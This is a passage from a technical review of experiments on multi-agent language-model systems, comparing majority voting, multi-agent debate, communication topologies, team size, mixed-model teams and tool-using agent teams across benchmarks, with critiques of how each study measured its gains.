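Voting can also be used to choose each step of an agent that uses tools. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) had a model propose several next actions on a website and carried out the most popular one. On WebArena-Lite, going from 10 proposals per step to 20 gave a negligible gain. On Online-Mind2Web, success fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 20.2% with five and 15.1% with 20, probably because proposals with the same meaning but different wording split the vote, so a worse action could win. The SWE-bench agents of Brown and colleagues avoided this problem because each finished its own attempt before any selection, and tests were then run on the resulting code.

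## Experiments on debate among agents

Agents in a debate can persuade each other, which they cannot do in a plain vote. A right answer held by a minority can therefore spread, but so can a mistake. Experiments since 2023 have examined which effect is larger, and whether debate improves the result of the vote that usually follows it.

### The procedure and its first results

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of debate that most later work uses. In the first round, several copies of a model answer a question separately. In the second, each copy receives the others' responses and an instruction to use them as advice in updating its answer. Further rounds repeat this step. Later studies usually take a majority vote over the answers from the last round.

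One question in these experiments describes a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 595 gems. One agent answered 225 and another 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds, and answered 560. In the third round it accepted 595.

The main experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds, with 100 questions in most tasks:

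| Task | One agent | One agent reviewing its own answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 63.9% | 57.7% | not tested | 71.1% |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0% | 68.3% | not tested | 73.8% |

Accuracy on arithmetic kept rising with more agents, and with more rounds of debate up to four. In some debates every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have produced. Prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

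These results are good evidence that debate beats a single answer, but weaker evidence that it beats a vote. Debate's four-point lead over voting on GSM8K is smaller than the statistical uncertainty, so only arithmetic shows a clear advantage. Du and colleagues did not test voting on factual tasks because free-form responses are hard to compare, but it would have been easy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. Debate also needs at least two answers from each agent, while a vote needs only one.

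### Debate against voting

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) compared three debate procedures with self-consistency and other prompting methods on seven sets of questions, mostly using GPT-3.5. They ran many configurations of each method and plotted accuracy against cost in dollars, rather than setting a single budget. Accuracy tended to rise with spending, but no method was best on every set. On US medical licensing questions, the best configuration of Du's debate procedure scored 64% and the best self-consistency configuration 60%. On the clinical part of MMLU, self-consistency scored 78% and Du's procedure 73%. Medprompt, which combines several reasoned answers without debate, did best overall and cost less than the debates.

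Picking the best configuration after seeing the results overstates the performance of methods with many settings. Smit and colleagues therefore also chose each method's settings using other datasets in the same category. With these settings, self-consistency and Medprompt did best on medical questions. On non-medical questions, a single agent beat every method except self-consistency and one of the debate procedures.

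To separate discussion from voting, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, took a vote among five agents before any debate and compared it with votes after two, three and five rounds of discussion. These are average scores on seven benchmarks when every agent could read every other:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
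| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate scored lower than a plain vote, even though two rounds of debate required three times as many answers. Qwen's entire drop came from one simple arithmetic test, on which it scored 99% with the vote and 76% with debate. Without that test, Qwen scored almost the same with the vote (73.2%) as with two rounds of debate (73.4%). Llama still scored higher with the vote on the other six benchmarks. A larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.3% on GSM8K with a vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate.

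A stricter comparison gives debate and voting the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine separate answers from the same model. Averaged over 23 small models, debate beat a single agent by 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but it had no advantage over the vote. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also gave both methods the same computation limit and found debate only slightly ahead of voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

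### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a simple model of belief. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and adds one to an answer's weight each time it reads that answer from another agent. Suppose an agent has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average three will be right, which gives (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), or 60% again. The agent's belief rises to 73% if all five are right and falls to 47% if only one is, but its expected value stays at 60%, so the belief is what mathematicians call a martingale.

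In this model, discussion can still make the vote less accurate, because it makes the agents' errors more alike without changing any agent's expected accuracy. In the experiments, the agents' average individual accuracy did stay almost the same from round to round.

The martingale result depends on the assumption that agents count answers and ignore arguments. If a sound argument persuades better than a faulty one, belief should drift towards the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and co-authors that debate can beat a vote under different assumptions about how agents learn from each other. The two theorems don't contradict each other, and only experiments can show which assumptions fit a given team.

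Choi and colleagues also tested how much accuracy would improve if debate moved agents towards the correct answer. When the software prevented agents from changing a correct answer, Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%. This method needs an answer key, so the result indicates how much a reliable verifier could add. A practical substitute, in which agents sometimes adopted the previous round's majority answer, reached 76.3% after two rounds, still just below the plain vote.

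### Agents that give up right answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied what happens to individual answers during debate. They built ten kinds of three-agent team from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The agents in each team first answered the question, then debated for two rounds. Each test used 100 questions and five repetitions.

On CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, all ten teams did worse after debate than in a vote beforehand. Seven of the ten did worse on MMLU, but only four did on GSM8K. The largest drop was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. Many of the other changes were small enough to be due to chance.

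More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Abandoning an answer that no other agent gives is often sensible, since such an answer is usually wrong, but it fails on the questions where debate could improve on a vote. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. This didn't significantly reduce the harmful switches, and in many cases there were more of them.

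### A law for effective team size

All these experiments used small teams. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to thirty and proposed a law for the share of a team that counts as independent:

*R*(*N*) = effective size / *N* = 1 / (1 + *c*(*N* − 1)*N*^(−β))

This is the design-effect formula with a correlation of *cN*^(−β), so *c* sets the overall level of agreement and β sets how quickly agreement falls as the team grows. The law has three regimes:

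- **Hard ceiling (β = 0):** the effective size approaches 1/*c*, however many agents join.
- **Sublinear growth (β between 0 and 1):** the effective size grows roughly as *N*^β/*c*. At β = 0.25, doubling it takes about 16 times as many agents.
- **Linear growth (β of 1 or more):** the effective size grows in proportion to the team.

A model of conformity explains why debate should lead to a hard ceiling. In each round, an agent outside the majority reads *k* other agents, and each one that holds the majority answer has a fixed chance α of winning it over. If almost all agents hold the majority answer, the agent keeps its own with probability (1 − α)^*k*. After τ rounds, about (1 − α)^(*k*τ) of the original disagreement remains. With α = 5%, this is 54% whether agents read four others for three rounds or two others for six. The formula doesn't include the number of agents in the team, so agreement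 stays the same as the team grows and β is zero.

Experiments partly support this. On GSM-Hard, a set of 1,017 difficult word problems with numerical answers, ten-agent teams reached nearly the same level of agreement under those two arrangements, between 0.66 and 0.69. But the measured chance of conversion per peer fell from 6.2% in teams of five to 1.4% in teams of thirty.

In the main experiment, copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered separately and then revised their answers twice. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with two controls. In one, each agent saw only its own previous answer, presented as if it came from a peer. In the other, it saw other agents' responses to unrelated questions. These are the results for thirty agents:

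| Questions | Effective size, debate | Effective size, own answer | Effective size, irrelevant text | Accuracy, one agent | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 | 55.5% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| GPQA | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 | 30.3% | 31.8% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 | 10.0% | 26.4% | 28.2% |

On GSM-Hard, the group's effective size stayed below two when agents influenced each other and grew to about six when they did not. Two other small models showed the same difference. Agents that reviewed their own answers improved in accuracy at least as much as agents that debated, so most of the gain from debate came from looking at the question again. Debating agents also had to read roughly ten times as many tokens.

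Individual agents did learn from one another. In ten-agent debates on GSM-Hard, 8.8% of agents went from wrong to right and 0.5% from right to wrong. This differs from what Wynn and colleagues saw, perhaps because few agents started with a right answer and could switch to a wrong one. When most of the team was right, the agents who disagreed usually adopted the majority's answer. That raises the agents' average accuracy but doesn't change the result of the vote, which was already correct.

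Debate also makes agreement among agents a weaker sign that their answer is correct. On GPQA, all thirty debaters settled on the same wrong answer for 48% of the questions. When irrelevant text replaced the peer answers, they did so for 11%.

### What the effective sizes measure

The effective sizes in the table measure the variety of a team's answers. If *H* is the entropy of those answers in bits, the effective size is 2^*H*, so a team that splits evenly between two answers has an effective size of two. Suppose 30 agents answer independently, and 27 choose the right answer while the other three choose the same wrong one. The vote is right, but the effective size is only 1.4. On a four-choice question, the effective size cannot exceed four, even if 30 agents guess at random. A ceiling on effective size in multiple-choice tests is therefore partly a result of how it is measured.

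Bertalanič and Fortuna also treat separate answers as uncorrelated, which holds only for repeated attempts at one question. Across all of MMLU-Hard, first answers already agreed almost completely. Thirty agents that never communicated therefore have an effective size of about 1.1, the same as agents that debated, so debate cannot have caused the ceiling. On GSM-Hard, first answers agreed only about half the time, and the effective size fell from 4.7 before discussion to 1.8 after it, so debate did make the answers less varied.

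That lost variety was mostly different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna scored answers only as right or wrong, the effective size of the two controls on GSM-Hard was also capped, at about 1.4, compared with 1.1 for debate. This explains why an effective size of six gave no large advantage in accuracy.

The prompts may have favoured taking a second look at a problem over discussing it. The template asked agents to answer first and give their reasoning afterwards, so they could not work through a problem before answering. This may partly explain the low first-round score on GSM-Hard. The software also cut each peer's message to 120 tokens, which is often too short for a full argument.

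The law fits the curves well, but a close fit is easy to achieve when the effective size stays between one and two, so prediction is a harder test. Curves fitted to teams of two, three and five predicted the effective size of larger Qwen teams with an average error of 5.5%. A simpler formula with β fixed at zero had an error of 8.3%, so the second parameter improves the predictions only modestly.

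Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and all the main tasks were short questions answered without tools. Stronger models had even smaller effective sizes. Five copies of Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning had an effective size of 1.02 on MMLU-Hard, but a single copy was already right 87% of the time, and agents that all answer correctly have to agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, their strongest model, only as a single agent. The experiments therefore don't show how many agents are useful on a long project, where one agent can contribute a file or a fact that another lacks.

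### Where debate has beaten voting

Debate has the most room to improve a team's answer when the majority is wrong but some agent is right. *When Debate Helps* (2026) builds teams for this situation by choosing agents that tend to be right on different questions. At matched budgets, such teams could improve on ordinary debate. Wynn and colleagues saw a similar gain in a team with one agent from each of their three models, whose accuracy on MMLU rose from 57.8% to 63.4% after debate.

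Assigned roles can help too. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. On medical questions, two rounds of debate scored 84.2%, while voting scored 82.4%. On GSM8K, with a similar set of roles, debate scored 80.3%, while voting scored 93.7%.

How well debate works depends heavily on how much the agents are told to disagree. One procedure tested by Smit and colleagues has an "angel" that answers, a "devil" that objects, and a judge that decides. It originally did worst on the medical licensing questions, but telling the devil to agree 90% of the time made it the best method, ahead of self-consistency and Medprompt. Part of this gain came from no longer forcing the devil to object to right answers. More disagreement worked better on a set of arithmetic questions where the obvious answer is wrong. The best setting carried over from GPT-3.5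 to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral.

Some newer papers also report an advantage for debate. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports 54.04% on GPQA with debate and 52.53% with a simple vote, a difference of three questions if the test had the usual 198. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) attribute debate's failures to the usual incentives, because agents told to win produce misleading arguments and agents told to reach consensus drop useful objections. A collaborative procedure detected errors better than earlier forms of debate, although outperforming other debate methods is easier than outperforming a vote.

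The evidence for debate is stronger when participants have different information. According to *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), debate beat direct question answering in earlier experiments where the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Results were mixed when the debaters and the judge had the same information. In most of the experiments on short questions, every agent had the same question and the same knowledge.

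The designs also vary little. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 studies, found that most let every agent read every other agent's full messages, keep only a short memory of the discussion, and end with a vote. Researchers had settled on this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives.

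## Experiments on communication networks, team size and mixed models

Networks in which each agent reads messages from only some of the others need fewer messages than the usual debate and can hold far more agents. Experiments on these networks have had mixed results on whether adding agents helps. In one, the quality of the work rose until there were about a hundred agents, while in another, four agents did much worse than one.

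### Passing a draft through a network

The largest of these experiments used more than a thousand agents on one task. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes MacNet, a system in which a piece of work, such as a program or a short text, improves as it moves through a network. The network is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its nodes are joined by one-way links, or edges, and no path leads back to its start. Each node has an actor agent that produces work, and each edge has a critic agent that comments on that work.

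Suppose an edge leads from actor A to actor B. A shows its draft to the critic on that edge, the critic suggests changes, and B writes the next version. B then shows this version to the critics on its own outgoing edges. An actor with several incoming edges has to merge several drafts. Agents pass on only the draft, not the discussion behind it. As a result, in a full mesh, where every pair of nodes has an edge, the amount of text the last agent reads grows in proportion to the number of nodes *N* instead of *N*².

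The number of agents is the number of nodes plus the number of edges, and each edge needs at least two rounds of interaction. The cost therefore depends heavily on the topology:

| Topology | Edges for *N* nodes | Agents at 16 nodes | Agents at 64 nodes | Minimum rounds at 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, star or tree | *N* − 1 | 31 | 127 | 126 |
| Layered | *N*(√*N* − 1) | 64 | 512 | 896 |
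| Full mesh | *N*(*N* − 1)/2 | 136 | 2,080 | 4,032 |

The figures for layered networks assume √*N* layers of √*N* nodes, with every node linked to all nodes in the next layer. Qian and colleagues also tested random networks, made by removing edges from a mesh. These took about half as long as the full mesh.

All agents ran on GPT-3.5. With about four nodes, the networks had these scores, in per cent:

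| Method | MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | HumanEval (short programs) | Software projects | Sentence writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 35.4 | 61.0 | 72.2 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| Chain | 66.3 | 37.2 | 80.6 | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| Star | 44.6 | 55.5 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 62.7 |
| Tree | 34.2 | 48.8 | 80.4 | 77.2 | 60.2 |
| Layered | 27.8 | 49.4 | 76.2 | 71.8 | 56.3 |
| Full mesh | 68.3 | 51.2 | 77.9 | 55.3 | 63.2 |
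| Random | 68.8 | 52.4 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

The random network had the best average, but no topology was best on every task, and a single agent beat every network on HumanEval. Networks that fan out from a few nodes to many did substantially better than the same networks reversed, probably because merging several drafts into one is hard.

Much of the advantage of the chain, mesh and random networks comes from MMLU, where the single-agent baseline looks too low. The single agent scored 35%, and random guessing would score 25%. In "More Agents Is All You Need", one copy of GPT-3.5 scored 59% on MMLU and a vote among 40 copies scored 70%. The questions and prompts may have differed, but the best networks in this experiment did no better than that vote.

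### The S-shaped curve

Qian and colleagues then increased the number of nodes from one to 64 by repeated doubling. Average quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. They call this a collaborative scaling law and describe it with a logistic curve:

quality = *d* + *g* / (1 + e^(−*s*(log *N* − *m*)))

Here *d* is the lower level, *g* is the total gain, *m* is the value of log *N* at which half the gain is reached, and *s* is the steepness. Performance levelled off at around a hundred agents in most topologies. Qian and colleagues suggest 16 nodes as a reasonable size, which means 31 agents in a chain but 136 in a mesh.

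The curve is S-shaped when network size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same space. When plotted against *N* itself, the curve can show diminishing returns from the first agent, and it always does if the formula uses natural logarithms and *s* is 1 or less. The formula also has four adjustable parameters per topology, fitted to about seven network sizes, so a close fit is weak evidence for a law.

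Qian and colleagues suggest that quality rises because having more critics brings up rarer issues. In their software projects, networks of up to eight nodes discussed about a dozen kinds of issue, while larger ones discussed dozens. This pattern follows the coverage formula, with comments in place of attempts. Actors made 93% of the changes that critics suggested. The work was also 7.5 times longer with 16 nodes than with one, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that longer work does better on some of their measures. Part of the measured rise in quality may therefore come from larger networks writing more.

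### Identical agents speaking in turn

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler design. One to eight copies of a model, each with its own personality, beliefs and expertise, speak in a fixed order for three rounds. Every agent reads everything said so far, and the first agent writes the final answer. Doubling the number of agents doubles the number of turns and roughly doubles the text read at each turn, so the total amount of text read grows roughly with the square of the team size.

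Small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got worse as agents joined. Results for models with about 70 billion parameters depended on the subject and the set-up:

| Subject | Llama-3.1-70B, speaking in turn | Qwen2.5-72B, inputs of equal length | Llama-3.1-70B, open group chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 53% alone, 25% with eight | Best with four (73%), 65% with eight | Best with four or five (75%), 50% with six |
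| College physics | Best with seven (51%) | Best with three to six (73%), lower with eight | Best with five (71%) |
| Philosophy | 94% alone, 61% with four, 75% with eight | Best with four or six (98%) | 94% with two, 87% with eight |

Llama's score on formal logic also fell, from 59% with one agent to 25% with eight. Li, Gu and colleagues conclude that extra agents hurt performance most on logical tasks, because one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. In one of their transcripts, three agents had to find the zeros of *x*⁵ + 3*x*³ + *x*² + 2*x* in arithmetic modulo 5. One agent substituted 2 into a different polynomial, and the others accepted the result. Nobody tried 3 or 4, so the team missed one of the two zeros. On philosophy, Llama partly recovered because many agents repeated the standard answer, which outweighed the odd interpretations that had misled smaller teams.

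To test whether longer inputs caused the losses, Li, Gu and colleagues added neutral filler so that teams of every size read the same amount of text. Qwen's accuracy still rose and then fell, and they attribute the fall to coordination. The result suggests that length is not the whole explanation. But filler is easier to ignore than another agent's plausible mistake, so the problem may be misleading content more than the work of coordinating. They also ran this test on Qwen, although Llama had shown the steepest losses.

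The best team sizes in the table are very uncertain. Each subject had only 17 questions, which the teams answered three times. Qwen's drop in algebra from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers out of 51. The group-chat scores of 75% and 50% are impossible with 17 questions or 51 answers, so those runs probably left some questions out. For Llama in college physics, the paper gives the best size as seven in one place and four in another. The large fall in logic is much less likely to be due to chance than the peak at any particular team size.

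### Why the curves disagree

Kim and colleagues write that scaling by collaboration shows no significant universal pattern. They cite a general survey of language-model agents rather than a replication of the MacNet experiment, so the claim does not refute the S-shaped curve. Their own teams had at most nine agents and used tools. One Gemini model did best with seven agents, while a stronger one did best with fewer in a peer-to-peer team.

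The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement. MacNet's average includes scores for software and sentences, which are higher when the work covers more requirements, and another critic can nearly always find something to add. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, so once an agent has found it, further discussion can only keep it or replace it with a wrong one. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, did rise, but from a baseline barely above guessing.

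A weaker base model has more room to improve, which helps explain why networks of GPT-3.5 gained so much. But agents also have to be capable enough to recognise a good comment and keep track of the problem, and the small models that Li, Gu and colleagues tested apparently were not. Neither study tested a current frontier model, so their best team sizes are of little use to someone building a system today.

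The designs also differ in what agents read. Agents in MacNet receive a draft, while those in the experiments by Li, Gu and colleagues receive the entire conversation. In both, all agents start with the same task and the same model, so an additional agent may contribute a different line of thought but no facts that the others could not have supplied. Other experiments instead give agents private evidence or mix models.

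### Agents with different information

In *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag, and the agents have to name the country by exchanging guesses. Some pieces are decisive and others misleading. For example, a black area distinguishes Yemen's flag from Austria's, but a red and white area could belong to either.

*Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, Shaw's account from the company behind the research, reports that when copies of GPT-4o talked in pairs, accuracy rose up to 16 agents, was flat at 32, and was lower at 64 and 128. In one run with the French flag, a group of four lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru. Small groups more often agreed on a wrong country, while large groups more often stayed divided.

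Pavlova and Tanaka explain the division with a model in which agents who see clear evidence keep their answer and the rest copy what they hear. In one setting, 29% of agents see evidence for the right country and 16% see evidence for a rival. The chance that nobody has evidence for a rival is 50% in a group of four but only 6% in a group of 16. Agents with conflicting evidence can't convert one another, so the disagreement lasts. The model reproduces the peak in accuracy only when Pavlova and Tanaka add a bias in how undecided agents copy, which they chose to match their experiments.

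The decline is also less damaging than it seems, because accuracy here means the average share of agents who name the right country, and a divided group could still be right in a final vote. Each agent remembers only the last eight messages, so no agent in a large group can weigh all the evidence. When every agent could see all the current guesses, prompts that encouraged agents to take account of others raised accuracy from 54% to 81%.

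Some tasks require the whole network to coordinate. In *AgentsNet* (2025), agents that can message only their neighbours must solve problems such as electing a single leader. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell steadily as the network grew beyond 20 agents, and was nearly zero at 100. But the task also gets harder as agents are added. If every agent has to get its own part right and each independently does so 97% of the time, all 20 agents succeed in 54% of attempts, and all 100 in 5%. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) used the same kind of test with four to 100 agents and a fixed model. Only the full mesh reached consensus consistently, so its many links can be worthwhile when every agent must agree.

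A sparse network can use far more tokens than its number of links suggests. A chain and a star of 25 agents both have 24 links, but in *CypherMAS* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents route messages, DeepSeek-V4-Flash read 4.95 million tokens per run in a chain and 0.68 million in a star. In a ring, which has one more link than a chain, it read 6.28 million. Agents reread their conversation history at each step. Token use was highest in runs where they kept forwarding messages until they reached the limit of 2,048.

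Total output can keep growing even as coordination gets worse. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), teams of 10 agents running OpenAI's o3-mini completed 103 tasks on average, and teams of 20 completed 187. Output per agent fell by only 9%, although the benchmark's own efficiency score halved and the agents sent a third more messages per task. If the same growth continued, the parallelization exponent would be about 0.86, but two team sizes are too few to establish that. These agents also completed many separate tasks, which are easier to divide among agents than one hard problem.

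### Mixed teams and uniform teams

Yang and colleagues give the most detailed argument for adding different agents instead of more of the same. It starts from their limit on the information that a transcript *Z* can add about the right answer *Y* to a question *X*:

*I*(*Z*;*Y*|*X*) ≤ *H*(*Y*|*X*)

Here *H* is the remaining uncertainty. The left side sums one contribution from each agent's turn. Each contribution counts only what earlier turns had not supplied, so a repeated argument adds nothing.

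Yang and colleagues describe how fast a team approaches the limit by counting effective channels, meaning sources of evidence that do not duplicate one another. If each channel has a chance α of finding each piece of the missing evidence, then *K* channels recover at least a share 1 − (1 − α)^*K* on average. At α = 0.3, this minimum share is 30% with one channel, 76% with four and 94% with eight. The calculation assumes that channels find evidence independently, so it shows why returns would diminish but not at what point they do so for real agents.

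Because *K* depends on the unknown answer, Yang and colleagues estimate it with a measure, *K*\*, that needs no answer key. Another model turns each agent's reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A table of the similarities between all pairs of vectors, divided by the number of agents, has eigenvalues λ that add up to one. Then

*K*\* = 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σ λ log₂ λ

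Two agents count as 1.22 channels if their vectors have a similarity of 0.9, and as two channels if the similarity is zero. Bertalanič and Fortuna use the same kind of formula for effective team size, but they apply it to final answers instead of to reasoning.

The experiments used Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. Personas are short role descriptions, such as "expert mathematician".

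| Team | Agents needed to match 16 uniform agents (vote / debate) | Best accuracy at any size (vote / debate) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 16 / 16 | 65.5% / 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 8 / 12 | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Three models, no personas | 4 / 4 | 71.5% / 71.3% |
| Three models, different personas | 2 / 2 | 76.9% / 77.4% |

Two fully mixed agents scored 67.7% with a vote, while 16 uniform agents scored 65.3%. With debate, the scores were 67.9% and 65.5%. Yang and colleagues found that uniform teams stopped improving at about four agents and mixed teams at about eight.

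Diversity cannot explain the result for two voters, however. When two voters disagree, the vote is tied, and if a coin toss breaks the tie, the team's accuracy is the average of its two members' accuracies, no matter how different their mistakes are. The two mixed agents must therefore have been more accurate individually, or some other tie-breaking rule must have favoured the better one. The uniform score is also an average over teams of all three models, including the weakest, so a mixed team can beat it without beating the best model. In another comparison, both kinds of team used the same three models and differed only in their personas. Two varied agents scored 72.5% in a vote, slightly below the 73.6% of 16 uniform agents, but 16 varied agents scored 81.1%, so variety did help in larger teams.

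*K*\* does not reliably identify useful variety either. On a set of school science questions, giving agents personas raised *K*\* from 1.20 to 1.35 but improved the vote's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Mixing models raised *K*\* less, to 1.25, but improved accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas may mainly change how agents phrase their reasoning. Yang and colleagues also report that accuracy is high when right answers come with more varied reasoning than wrong ones. Checking for this pattern requires the answer key, and the pattern is partly automatic, because a larger group of right answers has more room for variety.

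Mixing models looks less favourable when mixed teams are compared with a strong uniform team. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on a web-research benchmark. The mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Peer-to-peer mixed teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member.

Mixing models is most likely to help when they are about equally good and make different mistakes. In the flag experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 named the country about equally often when working alone. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the piece of flag it saw, while GPT-5.4 more often named countries that the piece ruled out. Among teams of eight whose members could see one another's guesses, the most accurate teams combined the two models.

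## Experiments that split a fixed budget among agents using tools

Most of the teams described so far only exchanged text. Agents with tools also search, edit files and build on the results of earlier actions, so dividing a task among them can go wrong in more ways. The largest experiment on such teams is by Kim and colleagues. Their first preprint, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark, and either a single agent or one of four kinds of team. A revised preprint covered 260, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

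### How the comparison worked

Kim and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging in ability from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, and kept the prompts and tools the same for single agents and teams. In an independent team, three agents worked separately and joined their outputs without a vote. In an orchestrator team, one agent directed three subagents. In a peer-to-peer team, three agents debated for three rounds. A hybrid team used the orchestrator design but also had some direct messages between subagents.

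The study describes the budgets as equal, with the same maximum number of total steps and about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but the settings it lists don't match that description. A single agent could take ten steps, while three peers taking three steps in each of three rounds could take 27, and three subagents taking three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. The orchestrator team also succeeded about as often as the single agent but had less than a third as many successes per token, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the count of reasoning tokens left out much of its text. The teams probably had larger budgets than the single agent, which makes their losses more striking and their gains harder to interpret.

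### Results by task

These are average success rates across models:

| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Workbench | Email, calendars and customer records | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
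| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% |

The study mostly reports relative changes. The orchestrator's 80.8% gain on financial analysis, for example, is a gain of 28 percentage points. Kim and colleagues attribute it to questions that can be divided, so that one agent studies revenue while others study costs and competitors. But the single agent was limited to ten steps and may have run out of them, and 45 steps might have helped it as much as three subagents did.

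On PlanCraft, every kind of team had a success rate 39% to 70% lower than the single agent's, with the hybrid team losing the least. Each crafting action changes the inventory that the next action depends on. When a team divided crafting a wall into three jobs, two of the jobs didn't need a separate agent, but the team still spent part of its budget assigning them and reporting back.

The other effects were smaller. On web browsing, the task closest to what Anthropic's research system does, the best team gained 9.2%, or three percentage points. Teams whose agents communicated lost one to three points on software repair. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks per configuration, so one task moves a score by five points, and one model's score is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

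Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score and proposed that teams help below about 0.40 and hurt above it. However, the largest gain was on Finance Agent, which scores 0.407, and the largest loss was on PlanCraft, which scores 0.419, so both fall on the same side of the threshold. The scores also partly reflect how much teams had lost on each benchmark, so they don't independently predict the results. Whether later steps depend on earlier ones explains the results better.

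### The cost of coordination

The study measures coordination overhead by counting turns, each of which is one round of reasoning and response:

| Form | Turns per task | Overhead | Error amplification in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Peer-to-peer | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

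The preprint sometimes treats these overheads in turns as extra tokens, although turns vary in length. The hybrid team took six times as many turns as a single agent without succeeding more often. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred in 12.4% of the hybrid team's runs and 1.8% of the orchestrator team's.

On the first four benchmarks, the team of independent agents failed 63% of the time and the single agent failed 53% of the time, a ratio of 1.2. Even a team that always failed would have failed only 1.9 times as often as the single agent, so the independent agents' error amplification of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of task failure rates. The revised preprint therefore distinguishes errors in traces, the records of what agents wrote and did, from failures at the task itself. Measured by task outcomes, amplification is about 1.1 to 1.3.

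The two measures differ so much because a trace can contain many errors, while a task can fail only once. Three agents write more text than one, so they have more chances to make mistakes. Some of those mistakes don't affect the answer, and others occur in tasks that the single agent would have failed anyway. The first preprint nevertheless defined amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities. In a summary for Google Research in January 2026, Kim and colleagues described it as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and presented the orchestrator as a safety feature. The evidence that the orchestrator improves safety is weaker than the contrast between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests. On the preprint's third measure, the rate of factual errors, teams whose agents checked each other's work did 22.7% better than a single agent, and the independent team did 4.6% worse.

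### The 45% threshold

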